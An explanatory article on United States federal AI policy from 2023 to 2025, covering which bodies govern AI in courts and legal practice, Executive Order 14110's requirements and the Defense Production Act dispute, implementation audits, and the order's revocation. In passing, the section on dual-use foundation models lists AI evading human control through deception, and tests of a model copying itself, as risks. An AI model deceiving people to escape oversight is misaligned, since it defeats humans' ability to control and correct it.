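# United States federal AI initiatives of 2023 and the regulation of AI in legal settings

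## Who has power over AI in courts and legal work

In 2023 the U.S. federal government produced more bills and rules on artificial intelligence (AI) than in any previous year. The best known is Executive Order 14110, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023 and President Donald Trump revoked on January 20, 2025. Generative AI, software that writes text on request, also became a problem for the courts that year. In June a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented.

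The two developments were less connected than their dates suggest. The New York judge imposed the fine under powers that courts had held long before chatbots existed, and no President could have ordered or forbidden it. American law divides power over AI in legal settings among Congress, the President, agencies, the courts and the states. "Legal settings" here means lawyers' work, courts, criminal justice, agency hearings, and legal tools that companies sell to the public. The effect of a federal document in any of these settings depended on what kind of document it was and whom it could bind.

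### Federal instruments in order of force

A statute is a law that Congress passes and the President signs, or that Congress passes over a veto. It binds private people, companies, agencies and courts. Only a later statute can repeal it, though courts can refuse to enforce a statute that violates the Constitution.

A regulation also has the force of law, but an agency (a body of the federal executive branch) writes it, and only where a statute has given the agency that power. *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021), a Congressional Research Service report, describes the usual process. The agency publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, takes public comments, answers the significant ones and publishes a final rule, which generally takes effect at least 30 days later. The regulation then binds the agency as well as the people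 it regulates. To repeal it, the agency generally has to go through the same steps again. If someone sues, the agency has to show that it had good reasons for the change and that it considered the people who had relied on the old rule. Congress can also overturn a regulation by passing an ordinary statute or by using a fast-track procedure under the Congressional Review Act.

An executive order is a written instruction from the President to the executive branch, and it is much quicker to make and revoke than a statute. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders* that an order has legal effect only if the President draws on a power that the Constitution gives the office or that Congress has delegated. It can therefore impose duties on private companies only where such a power covers them. An order stays in force after the President who issued it leaves office, until it is revoked or a court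 strikes it down. A new President can revoke it with a signature, without consulting anybody. Richards gives the example of a workplace notice telling federal contractors' workers that they need not join a union. George H. W. Bush ordered contractors to post it in 1992, Bill Clinton revoked that order in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in 2009. Congress can stop this cycle by writing an order's content into a statute.

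The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, issues memoranda that rank below the President's own orders. These memoranda typically turn a statute or presidential policy into tasks and deadlines for agencies. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, governs only agencies' own use of AI. It creates no rights for the public, so a person wronged by an agency's software cannot sue based on the memo alone. OMB can replace its memos, and M-25-21 replaced a Biden-era memo on the same subject. Biden's order was revoked separately, and Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* pointed out that the revocation did not undo actions agencies had already taken under the order.

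Guidance, an agency's published view of how it reads the law or plans to use its discretion, is the weakest of the five. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021), agencies can issue and withdraw it without public comment, and it generally binds neither them nor anyone else. The line between guidance and regulation is not always clear. A federal appeals court in Washington declined to review one piece of environmental guidance because state permitting authorities were free to ignore it, but reviewed another, despite its standard disclaimer, because it required those authorities to make up for gaps in existing rules when they wrote permits. Businesses may also feel pressure to follow nonbinding guidance because the agency that issued it often decides whom to investigate. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v.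 Raimondo*, judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even when the agency has put that reading into a full regulation.

### Who makes the rules in each legal setting

Lawyers answer mainly to the states. A state's supreme court, usually working through a state bar or a disciplinary office, admits people to practice, adopts the rules of professional conduct and can suspend or disbar those who break them. The American Bar Association publishes model rules, but these have no force until a state adopts them. Federal courts also rely on the state system and, according to the NOBC, the national association of lawyers who handle bar discipline, enforce state licensing decisions against attorneys who appear before them.

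Federal courts largely govern themselves. Congress creates the lower courts and can change their procedure by statute, but it lets judges draft most of the rules. Committees of the Judicial Conference, a body of senior federal judges under the Chief Justice, propose national rules of procedure and evidence. The Supreme Court adopts them, and Congress then has some months to block them. Individual judges add standing orders, which are general instructions for the cases before them. State courts have their own rules. *Rule and Standard for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court-Related Work* (Hill, 2025) presented California's, which required any court in the state that does not ban generative AI to adopt a policy on its use by December 15, 2025.

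In criminal justice, the Justice Department directs federal prosecutors and the FBI, but states, counties and cities run most of the police forces, prosecutors' offices and jails that people encounter. The Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that even Congress cannot order state officers to administer a federal program, so the federal government tends to influence state and local agencies through grants and the conditions attached to them.

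Agencies hold their own hearings, on disability benefits or deportation for example, where agency officials preside under agency regulations. For legal tools marketed to consumers, the Federal Trade Commission polices deceptive claims, and each state decides what counts as practicing law without a license. The Commission is an independent regulatory agency, which Congress set up to operate at some distance from the President.

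The President appoints federal judges with the Senate's consent but cannot direct them afterward, because the Constitution places the judicial power in the courts. Judges serve for life unless Congress impeaches and removes them, and nobody can cut their pay. The definitions in federal AI policy also leave out the courts. Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), applied to "agencies", which it defined using a statutory list of executive bodies minus the independent regulators. OMB's 2025 memo added the independent regulators back, but not the courts. Bowers and Sheffner note that the statute governing how agencies make regulations does not cover courts either.

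The President has no power over law licenses because the Constitution gives the President no authority over admission to a state bar and Congress has not delegated any. An executive order without a source of authority fails in court. Richards describes a 2018 case about an order by President Trump that would have withheld federal grants from "sanctuary" cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. A federal appeals court held the order unconstitutional because the power to spend belongs to Congress, which had not authorized the President to add that condition. An executive order telling every lawyer in the country how to use AI would very likely face the same objection. The executive branch does have one narrower power, which is to discipline lawyers who appear in agency hearings.

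### Four users of the same chatbot

Suppose four people ask the same chatbot to research a point of law, and it gives each of them a convincing citation to a case that does not exist. Each person puts the citation in a document without checking it.

When a private lawyer misuses AI in a brief filed in a federal civil case, the judge can discipline the lawyer, and no executive order or OMB memo applies. The director of the Administrative Office of the United States Courts, which runs the federal judiciary's administration, listed the judge's options in a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025). The judge can use the contempt power, refer the lawyer to the state bar, or impose sanctions under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under that rule, anyone who signs a filing certifies that existing law, or a non-frivolous argument, supports it. If the judge has a standing order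 on AI, the lawyer may also have violated that order.

Federal prosecutors answer to both the executive branch and the states that license them. As Justice Department employees, they must follow presidential orders, OMB memoranda and department policy on which AI tools to use and how. As lawyers, they must also follow state ethics rules, which a 1998 statute, the McDade-Murtha Amendment, applies to Justice Department attorneys "to the same extent and in the same manner" as to other attorneys in that state (quoted in Campaign Legal Center, 2026). According to the NOBC, the department punishes a breach of professional rules only if the attorney violated a clear standard intentionally or recklessly. A prosecutor who was merely careless with a chatbot might therefore avoid department discipline but still violate a state's duty of competence.

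The department and state ethics authorities now dispute who gets to investigate its lawyers first. In March 2026 the department proposed a regulation that would let the Attorney General halt state ethics investigations of its current and former lawyers while it conducts its own review, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Pushes to Sideline State Bar Ethics Investigations* (2026) reported. Officials say they need the regulation because of a surge in politically motivated complaints, while critics say it violates the 1998 statute, according to OPB's *DOJ wants to shield its lawyers from outside scrutiny* (2026). The statute's text seems to support the critics. It tells the Attorney General to make rules ensuring that department lawyers comply with state ethics law, and a special pause for those lawyers is hard to square with treating them in the same manner as other lawyers. In May the department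 also sued the body that disciplines lawyers in Washington, D.C., over its efforts to penalize federal officials, as De Haan (2026) reported in *DOJ Sues DC Bar for Disciplining Officials, Cites Ed Martin Charges*. The outcome of these disputes, which are not about AI, will determine who investigates when a prosecutor cites a case that AI invented.

A federal judge's clerk, who puts the citation into a draft opinion, is also a federal employee, but works in the judicial branch, where the President's orders and OMB's memos do not apply. The clerk is bound by the judge's instructions and any policies the judiciary has adopted. The judiciary had no national policy on AI in 2023. Federal courts did not all receive interim guidance until July 31, 2025. The Administrative Office describes that guidance as "general, non-technical suggestions", which include verifying everything an AI tool produces.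 The judge is responsible for the finished opinion. Congress can ask about mistakes in opinions, as the Judiciary Committee's chairman did in letters to two judges in October 2025, but it cannot rewrite the opinions.

Immigration judges, like the prosecutors in their courts, belong to the executive branch. They work for the Justice Department's Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR). Under an EOIR memo (2025), staff may not use unauthorized AI services on government equipment, M-25-21 applies to them, and adjudicators who misuse generative AI may face discipline. Unlike federal district judges, immigration judges need management's approval to issue a standing order on how the parties may use AI. The memo formally preserves adjudicators' independent judgment, and EOIR told them in a separate memo that each adjudicator alone determines how the law applies to an individual case. But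 they have less independence than federal judges, because the Attorney General can take over an immigration case and overrule the result.

### Federal AI policy before October 2023

Before Biden's order, the federal government had mostly published advice on AI and collected voluntary commitments. A December 2020 executive order on agencies' own use of AI was one exception, but the documents that attracted the most attention were not legally binding.

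The White House published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights on October 4, 2022. It contains five principles for automated systems: they should be safe and effective, they should not discriminate, they should protect people's data, people should get notice and an explanation when a system affects them, and people should be able to turn to a human instead. Applying these principles to criminal justice would have changed it considerably. A defendant scored by a risk assessment tool, which estimates how likely someone is to reoffend or miss court, would have learned of the score and could have asked a person to reconsider it.

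Despite its name, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights is not binding. Its legal disclaimer, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *About this document*, calls it a white paper that "does not constitute U.S. government policy". The office added that the principles do not limit lawful law enforcement activities, and that notice may be inappropriate where it would expose police sources and methods. The exemption was therefore widest in the legal setting where the principles would have mattered most. Officials presented the Blueprint as a beginning, and the announcement, the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), described the government's accompanying commitments as "only a down payment".

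The AI Risk Management Framework had a firmer legal basis. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards laboratory, to write a voluntary framework for trustworthy AI. NIST released it in January 2023. It divides the work of managing risk into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. A county court considering a risk assessment tool, for example, could govern by deciding who is responsible for the tool and who can switch it off. It could map by recording which decisions the scores will influence and whom they could harm, and measure by testing how often the scores are wrong and whether they are wrong more often for some groups than for others. It could then manage the risks it found by fixing the tool, limiting its use or not buying it. A court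 faces no penalty for skipping all four. NIST's advice can still reach courts that are not bound to follow it. The Administrative Office has passed material from NIST's AI resource center to federal judges, who were free to ignore it.

In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test their systems' security before release, both internally and with outsiders, share information about risks, protect their models from theft, and develop ways of telling users when AI had made a piece of content. They also promised to research bias and privacy and to report publicly on their systems' capabilities and limitations. Eight more companies signed up in September. No statute enforced the commitments, although the Federal Trade Commission can bring a deception case against a company that misleads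 consumers about its practices. The commitments covered how companies build and release AI, but barely addressed its use by lawyers or police departments. The most relevant to legal work was the promise to report limitations, since a lawyer could read those reports before relying on a chatbot for a brief.

Executive Order 14110 followed a month later. It listed the Blueprint and the NIST framework among the steps it was meant to build on, and this time the President gave agencies instructions they had to carry out.

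## What the October 2023 executive order required

Executive Order 14110 fills 36 pages of the Federal Register. In March 2024, Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technology, told a House subcommittee that by his calculation the order was 88 times as long as the median executive order. He said the only two longer orders contained the military's court-martial manual and a revision of it (House Oversight Committee, *White House Overreach on AI*, hearing transcript, 2024). Most of the order assigned tasks to federal officials. Only one part made direct demands on the companies that build AI, and those demands did not concern legal work.

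### Principles, tasks and deadlines

President Biden's order began with eight principles. AI should be safe and secure, and the government should promote innovation and competition, support workers, advance civil rights, protect consumers, protect privacy, manage its own use of AI responsibly, and lead other countries on AI. Agencies had to follow these principles when they carried out the rest of the order, but only "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". The principles placed no duties on anyone outside the executive branch.

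The later sections turn the principles into tasks, typically by directing a named official to produce something within a set number of days from October 30, 2023. The Secretary of Labor, for example, had 180 days to publish best practices for employers that use AI. Deadlines ran from 30 days, for some early steps at the Transportation Department, to 540 days, for the National Science Foundation to set up four research institutes. *By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counted 150 requirements, while Chilson counted 136 "deliverables" and the White House spoke of more than a hundred actions. The totals probably differ because one paragraph can contain several tasks and because some instructions impose a continuing duty with no finished product.

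The order required executive agencies to act, using the word "shall," but independent regulators, which its definition of "agency" excludes, were only "encouraged" to act and could decline. Under its paragraph on tenant screening software, which landlords use to check applicants, the Secretary of Housing and Urban Development "shall" issue guidance within 180 days on how the software can break fair housing law, and the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau "is encouraged to" do the same. The wording for the Federal Trade Commission was weaker still, encouraging it to "consider, as it deems appropriate, whether to exercise" powers it already had.

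Even some provisions that used "shall" required little. The Secretary of State had to "consider" starting a rulemaking on visa renewals, and could have complied by considering the idea and rejecting it. All the tasks depended on Congress providing the money. Under its last clause, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so if an official missed a deadline, the White House could complain, but a member of the public could not sue under the order.

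### Reports on the largest AI models

In section 4.2, Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from private companies within 90 days. Companies that were developing a "potential dual-use foundation model", or showed an intent to develop one, had to report three kinds of information on an ongoing basis:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected that training from sophisticated attackers;
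- who owned and held the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or do harm, and what the company had done to make the model safer.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report where it was and how powerful it was.

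The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that was trained on broad data, generally without people labeling the data first, had at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts), and could be used in many contexts. The model also had to perform very well, or be easy to modify to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were making it much easier for non-experts to create biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model that met this description counted even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from reaching the dangerous abilities.

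Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (basic calculations). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. A company can estimate how much computation training will take before it begins, but may not know whether a model can help someone make a weapon until the model exists.

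Engineers commonly estimate training computation by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data, and then multiplying by six. By this method, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, about an eighth of the general threshold, so the company training it would not have to report it. A model with a trillion parameters trained on the same data would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and the company would have to report it. The threshold for biological models was lower, so a much smaller model could qualify. One with 20 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of genetic data, would take about 1.2 × 10²³ operations, just over that threshold.

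The European Union's AI Act set a lower threshold, placing extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, 2024). The smaller of the two language models would therefore have faced extra duties in Europe but would not have had to be reported in the United States.

The threshold for clusters was based on speed rather than total operations. It covered machines in a single data center, connected by fast networking, with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*, a law firm's analysis, gives the speed of one Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip at the time, as 1,979 trillion operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would need about 50,500 chips to meet the threshold. If it ran constantly at full theoretical speed, which real clusters do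 not achieve, it could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days.

Few companies were close to these thresholds. On January 26, 2024, the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September 2024 it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would require quarterly reports. It estimated then that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the lowest computing threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". The reporting requirement was aimed mostly at future models from companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, which Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named as likely to be covered.

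Until NIST, the federal standards laboratory, issued guidance on red-teaming, section 4.2 required companies to report any tests they had run on their models relating to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. None of these tests measured whether a chatbot gave sound legal advice or invented court cases. Companies did not need the government's permission to train or release a model, and section 4.2 set no standard a model had to pass.

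Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who rented their computing power to train large models that could help with cyberattacks. This part of the order relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Section 4.2 imposed duties on private companies, so it needed a statute behind it. Biden cited the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to ensure that industry could supply the country's defense. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, sorts the Act's main powers by title. Title I covers prioritization and allocation, letting the government move its own orders ahead of other customers'. Title III covers incentives for production. Title VII includes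 the power to gather information, which Biden used.

Republicans objected within weeks. Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023) reported that Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called Biden's use of the Defense Production Act inconsistent because he had not used it to speed up environmental permits for semiconductor production. In February 2024, twenty state attorneys general wrote to the Secretary of Commerce that the Act lets the government promote production but not regulate a new technology. Nancy Mace, the Republican who chaired the March hearing, called the reporting requirement "quite frankly, illegal".

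Chilson made this argument most fully at that hearing. The Act addresses threats to American industry's ability to supply what national defense needs, and Chilson saw no such threat because the United States led the world in AI. Chilson also argued that the reports would not lead anyone to produce more AI. Congress was considering 28 AI bills at the time, and Chilson thought the President could not use an old defense statute to act before Congress did.

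In its September 2024 proposal, the Commerce Department relied on the Defense Production Act, which authorizes the President to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", expressly including information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. The department wrote that makers of military equipment, intelligence sensors and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need the most capable models to stay competitive. It argued that the government therefore had to know which models were coming, whether they were reliable enough for military use and whether an enemy could steal or disable them. It said the government also had to prepare for adversaries who might use such models to develop weapons.

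This answers Chilson's first two points fairly well. The information power covers studies of what industry can do, and the text the department quoted does not require a shortage or a plan to increase production. The reporting requirement was also less intrusive than some critics suggested. Section 4.2 required developers only to report test results, whereas Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told the subcommittee that they would have to submit to government-run red-teaming.

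The department's case was weaker on the limits of the power. Many industries matter to national defense, so the same reasoning could justify permanent reporting by makers of batteries, drones or medicines. Chilson complained that the order offered "no limiting principle", and Mace pointed out that an emergency power with no obvious end date had become a standing duty. Some of the information was also more closely linked to defense production than the rest. A military supplier has an obvious interest in whether a model can be hacked, but the risk that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, though important, has less to do with American industrial capacity.

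Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, the only witness the Democrats had invited, replied that Biden had turned to the Defense Production Act because Congress had not acted, and that lawmakers who disliked the result could pass a statute with clearer limits. Her argument explains the choice politically, but inaction by Congress does not give the President more power. Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, cited earlier Republican witnesses who had praised the order as a first step, but the passages he quoted did not address the Act.

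Critics also worried that the reports could be stolen. Mace noted that hackers had broken into the Commerce Secretary's email account in 2023, and cited a warning from John Villasenor of Brookings that the reports would give foreign spies a "target list". The department replied in its proposal that the Act makes such reports confidential, which limits what officials can publish but does not prevent hacking.

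The critics acknowledged that their objection was narrow. In written testimony, Chilson (2024) conceded that many of the order's other instructions were lawful and that Biden's legal authority was strongest when he told agencies how to manage their own AI. Mace welcomed the provisions on hiring AI specialists into government.

No court ruled on section 4.2 before the revocation, but its use of the Defense Production Act still matters as a precedent. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was reportedly threatening to use the Act against the AI company Anthropic. An analysis at The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, argued that Biden's order made it harder for the company to claim that the Act does not cover AI at all. It also stressed that Hegseth probably had Title I in mind, and that compelling a company to act is a much bigger step than asking it for information.

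### Standards, inventions, workers and privacy

The rest of the order mostly asked agencies for guidelines, reports and plans. NIST had 270 days to add a companion on generative AI to its voluntary risk framework, write guidelines for red-teaming, and begin work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities. The Commerce Department had 240 days to report on ways to label AI-generated content, detect it and trace where digital content came from. Biden asked for this work mainly to help people trust the government's own publications, but courts also need to tell whether a suspicious recording offered as evidence is real.

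The order gave the Patent and Trademark Office 120 days to issue guidance to its examiners and to applicants on who counts as the inventor when AI helps with an invention, including examples in which AI played different roles. The office's director also had to recommend possible executive action on copyright, including whether AI-generated works deserve protection and how to treat copyrighted material used in training. The deadline for these recommendations depended on a study by the Library of Congress's Copyright Office.

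The Secretary of Labor's best practices for employers had to cover job losses, pay, safety and the data that employers collect about workers. The Secretary also had to issue guidance making clear that employers who monitor workers with AI must still pay for all hours worked, as the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 already required.

In the order's civil rights section, the Attorney General's main task was to report on AI in criminal justice, including sentencing and policing. The section also covered public benefits, which are relevant here because agencies decide who receives them and hear appeals from people they turn down. The Secretary of Health and Human Services had to publish a plan for states and localities that use automated systems to run benefit programs. The plan had to promote notice to recipients that such a system was in use, regular checks for unjust denials, and appeals to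 human reviewers. The Secretary of Agriculture had to issue similar guidance for the department's own programs, which include food assistance. Someone who lost food benefits because of an automated decision might gain a way to reach a person, but only if the state followed the guidance or another law required it.

To protect privacy, Biden told OMB to examine the personal information that agencies buy from data brokers, companies that collect and sell it. NIST had a year to help agencies judge claims of differential privacy, a mathematical technique for publishing facts about a group while strictly limiting what anyone can learn about an individual. The order also required funding for a research network on similar technologies.

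Some of the work from this period created binding rules that the order itself could not have imposed, because an agency already had a statute to rely on. For example, the Department of Health and Human Services issued a regulation under the Affordable Care Act that requires many healthcare organizations to look for and reduce discrimination in the AI tools they use to make decisions about care.

### Law as a "critical field"

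In section 2(e), the order's consumer protection principle, Biden wrote that protections against fraud, bias, privacy violations and other harms from AI were "especially important in critical fields" and named law as one of them, along with healthcare, financial services, education, housing and transportation. Later sections assigned officials tasks in five of these six fields, and the table lists the main tasks.

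| Field | What followed in the order |
|---|---|
| Healthcare | The Secretary of Health and Human Services shall set up an AI task force (90 days) and a program to track clinical errors that AI causes (365 days) |
| Financial services | The Treasury Secretary shall report on AI-specific cybersecurity risks (150 days); two regulators are encouraged to consider requiring checks for bias in lending models |
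| Education | The Secretary of Education shall develop guidance and a toolkit for school leaders (365 days) |
| Housing | The Secretary of Housing and Urban Development shall issue guidance on tenant screening and on digital advertising (180 days) |
| Transportation | The Secretary of Transportation shall have a departmental council assess the need for guidance (30 days) |
| Law | No consumer protection task |

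The criminal justice provisions cover police, prosecutors, courts and prisons, and the people those institutions act on. They do not protect someone who buys legal help from a software company.

A company selling a chatbot for writing wills and leases would have had no new duty under Section 2(e), because the section's principles applied only to agencies. Section 4.2 would have applied to the company only if it had trained an enormous model of its own. If the chatbot ran on another company's large model, that developer might have had to file reports, but these would have covered training, security and dangerous capabilities. A customer who relied on a will from the chatbot that turned out to be invalid in the customer's state could not have sued the company for breaking the order, because the order imposed no duty on the company and its last clause disclaims any new legal rights.

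Section 8 came closest to a consumer safeguard. It encouraged independent regulators to consider using "their full range of authorities" against fraud and other harms from AI. These could include the Federal Trade Commission's existing power to act against a company that exaggerated what its legal chatbot could do. The separate rules on the government's own use of AI could affect such a company's software contracts with federal agencies, but not its sales to the public.

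The Patent and Trademark Office came closer to regulating legal work when it issued guidance on using AI tools in proceedings before it. The guidance affected patent lawyers and others who file papers with the office, rather than the companies that sell them software. Section 2(e) of the order identified law as a field where AI mistakes could hurt people, but in practice makers of consumer legal software had no new duties.

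### How much agencies had done by January 2025

On the order's first anniversary, the Biden White House announced in *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) that agencies had completed every action due in the first year on schedule, "more than one hundred in all". Its examples include the NIST frameworks, the Labor Department's principles, the hiring of more than 250 AI practitioners, and agreements that let the Commerce Department's new U.S. AI Safety Institute test major models from two developers before release.

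Stanford HAI and its university partners checked the order line by line and marked a task as implemented only if they found enough public evidence apart from the White House's own fact sheets. Of the 21 tasks due within 90 days that the White House called complete, they could confirm 11, according to Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*. At 180 days they could confirm 49 of 69, or 71 percent. For example, the White House listed the section 4.2 reports as implemented in January 2024, but Stanford HAI's spreadsheet marked them "in progress", partly because the Commerce Department had not disclosed which companies had to comply.

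Agencies may have completed the remaining tasks, since some produced internal plans or reports to the President that outsiders might never see. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, could examine agency documents and interview officials. Its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that agencies had fully carried out all 13 of the management and hiring requirements it checked. However, GAO had chosen requirements with clear deliverables, so this result is weak evidence of how well agencies followed vaguer instructions.

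GAO's findings also cast some doubt on the words "on schedule". One of the 13 tasks was to issue a framework for approving AI tools, such as chatbots, for government cloud systems. Biden had given the General Services Administration 90 days to do this, until late January 2024. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) reported that agencies had completed all the 90-day actions. But according to GAO, the General Services Administration issued the framework on June 27, about five months late.

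By January 2025, agencies had probably done most of what the order required in its first year, but nobody outside the government had verified the whole list. Stanford's researchers last updated their tracker in June 2024. Their later paper, Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025), was published three days before the order was revoked. It examined a few requirements and found significant progress in appointing senior AI officials.

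Finishing a task usually meant publishing a document or creating a committee, and these counts did not measure whether employers, landlords or state benefit offices then changed what they did. Some work was also unfinished in October 2024, when the National Science Foundation had launched two of the four research institutes. Axios' *AI executive order hits 1 year mark* (2024) gave the deadline for all four as April 22, 2025, three months after Biden left office.

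## How the order was revoked and what outlived it

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed another order directing officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to undo whatever conflicted with the new administration's policy. Much of the work survived, at least for a while, because revoking an order does not withdraw the documents agencies produced under it.

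### The revocation and the review

Trump revoked Biden's AI order through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which lists it as item "ggg" among 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. In the opening section, Trump criticized diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism", but gave no reason for revoking the AI order.

Biden's 2022 order on policing and criminal justice and his February 2023 order on racial equity were also on the list, and both affected AI in legal settings. In the 2023 order, he had told agencies to protect the public from discrimination by algorithms.

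Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" (Federal Register, 2025), gave the reasons for the revocation on January 23. Its first section speaks of revoking AI policies, but the later sections contain no revocation clause. They refer to Biden's order as already "revoked" and deal with the consequences of its revocation. Even so, Executive Order 14179 is sometimes described as the order that revoked Biden's.

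Trump's new policy was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Three White House advisers, responsible for science, AI and national security, had to review all policies, regulations and other actions taken under Biden's order and identify any that conflicted with or hindered the new policy. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so. If an agency could not finish immediately, it had to grant whatever exemptions the existing rules allowed. The advisers also had 180 days to write an action plan, and OMB had 60 days to revise its two memoranda on the government's own use of AI.

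Trump qualified the instruction to agency heads with the words "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law", just as Biden had qualified the principles in the 2023 order. Agencies therefore still had to follow the usual procedure to repeal a regulation.

### What a revocation undoes

Once Biden's order was revoked on January 20, 2025, it no longer required officials to finish the tasks it had assigned. The National Science Foundation, for example, could still launch its remaining research institutes if its own statutes and budget allowed, but the order's April 2025 deadline no longer applied.

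Revoking the order did not by itself undo work that agencies had already finished. An agency publishes reports, technical standards and guidance in its own name, usually under powers that Congress has given it, and each document keeps whatever force it had until the agency withdraws it. The Justice Department's December 2024 report on AI in criminal justice, for instance, was still a published report after Biden's order ended. Trump also could not repeal the rule on discrimination by healthcare AI by revoking an executive order, because the Department of Health and Human Services had based the rule on the Affordable Care Act.

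Biden's AI order had amended a 2015 order in which President Obama declared a national emergency over cyberattacks. In March 2025, the White House told the Speaker of the House in a letter that Trump had revoked the AI order but that the emergency "remains in effect". The President therefore kept his emergency powers against foreign hackers.

The revocation had no immediate effect on most people in legal settings. Biden's order had never applied to private lawyers or federal judges' clerks, so their duties did not change. The revocation most directly affected agency officials and the few companies that had to report on very large models.

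### Four results of the 2023 order

The Commerce Department's permanent reporting rule for AI developers was the easiest to stop because it had never taken effect. The department published its proposal on September 11, 2024, accepted comments until October 11, and had not issued a final rule when Biden left office. A proposed rule is not binding, even if the agency never formally withdraws it. The revocation also ended the instruction in section 4.2 to collect reports in the meantime. A President could still use the Defense Production Act to try again, but the Trump administration chose a voluntary system.

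NIST published its generative AI profile on July 26, 2024, as a companion to its voluntary risk framework. The profile describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. Lawyers will recognize the one NIST calls "confabulation", in which a system confidently presents false content. NIST warned that a system may also invent citations to support its answer, which makes people more likely to trust the answer. It suggested that organizations check the sources and citations in a system's output before and after they start using the system.

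Neither the revocation nor the later AI Action Plan withdrew the profile, so a law firm or court can still use it as a checklist. In the Action Plan, however, the administration recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the main framework. The profile covers related subjects, including harmful bias, environmental effects and the integrity of information, so a revision of the framework could easily lead to changes in the profile too.

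The Patent and Trademark Office eventually replaced its guidance on AI-assisted inventions, which it had published on February 13, 2024. A federal appeals court had already held that only a human can be an inventor, but it left open how much the human had to do. In the original guidance, the office borrowed the test that courts use for joint inventors, which requires a person to make a significant contribution to the invention. The office advised that someone who merely presented a problem to an AI system might not qualify.

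The 2024 guidance stayed in place for ten months after the revocation. On November 28, 2025, the office rescinded it and published a replacement, which treats AI as a tool, much like laboratory equipment. The office reasoned that a tool cannot be a joint inventor, so the test for joint inventors does not apply to one person working with AI. Examiners ask instead whether that person conceived the invention, which in patent law means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. The joint-inventor test still applies when two or more people work together, whether or not they use AI.

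If a chemist asked a chatbot for a glue that works underwater and tried to patent the recipe it returned, the chemist would probably have contributed too little under the 2024 guidance. The replacement guidance raises a similar doubt, because the chatbot supplied the complete recipe and the chemist supplied only the goal. The outcome may therefore be the same in many cases, although the 2024 guidance made it easier for applicants to predict. A judge hearing a challenge to the patent would apply the patent statute and earlier decisions, and would not have to follow either version of the guidance.

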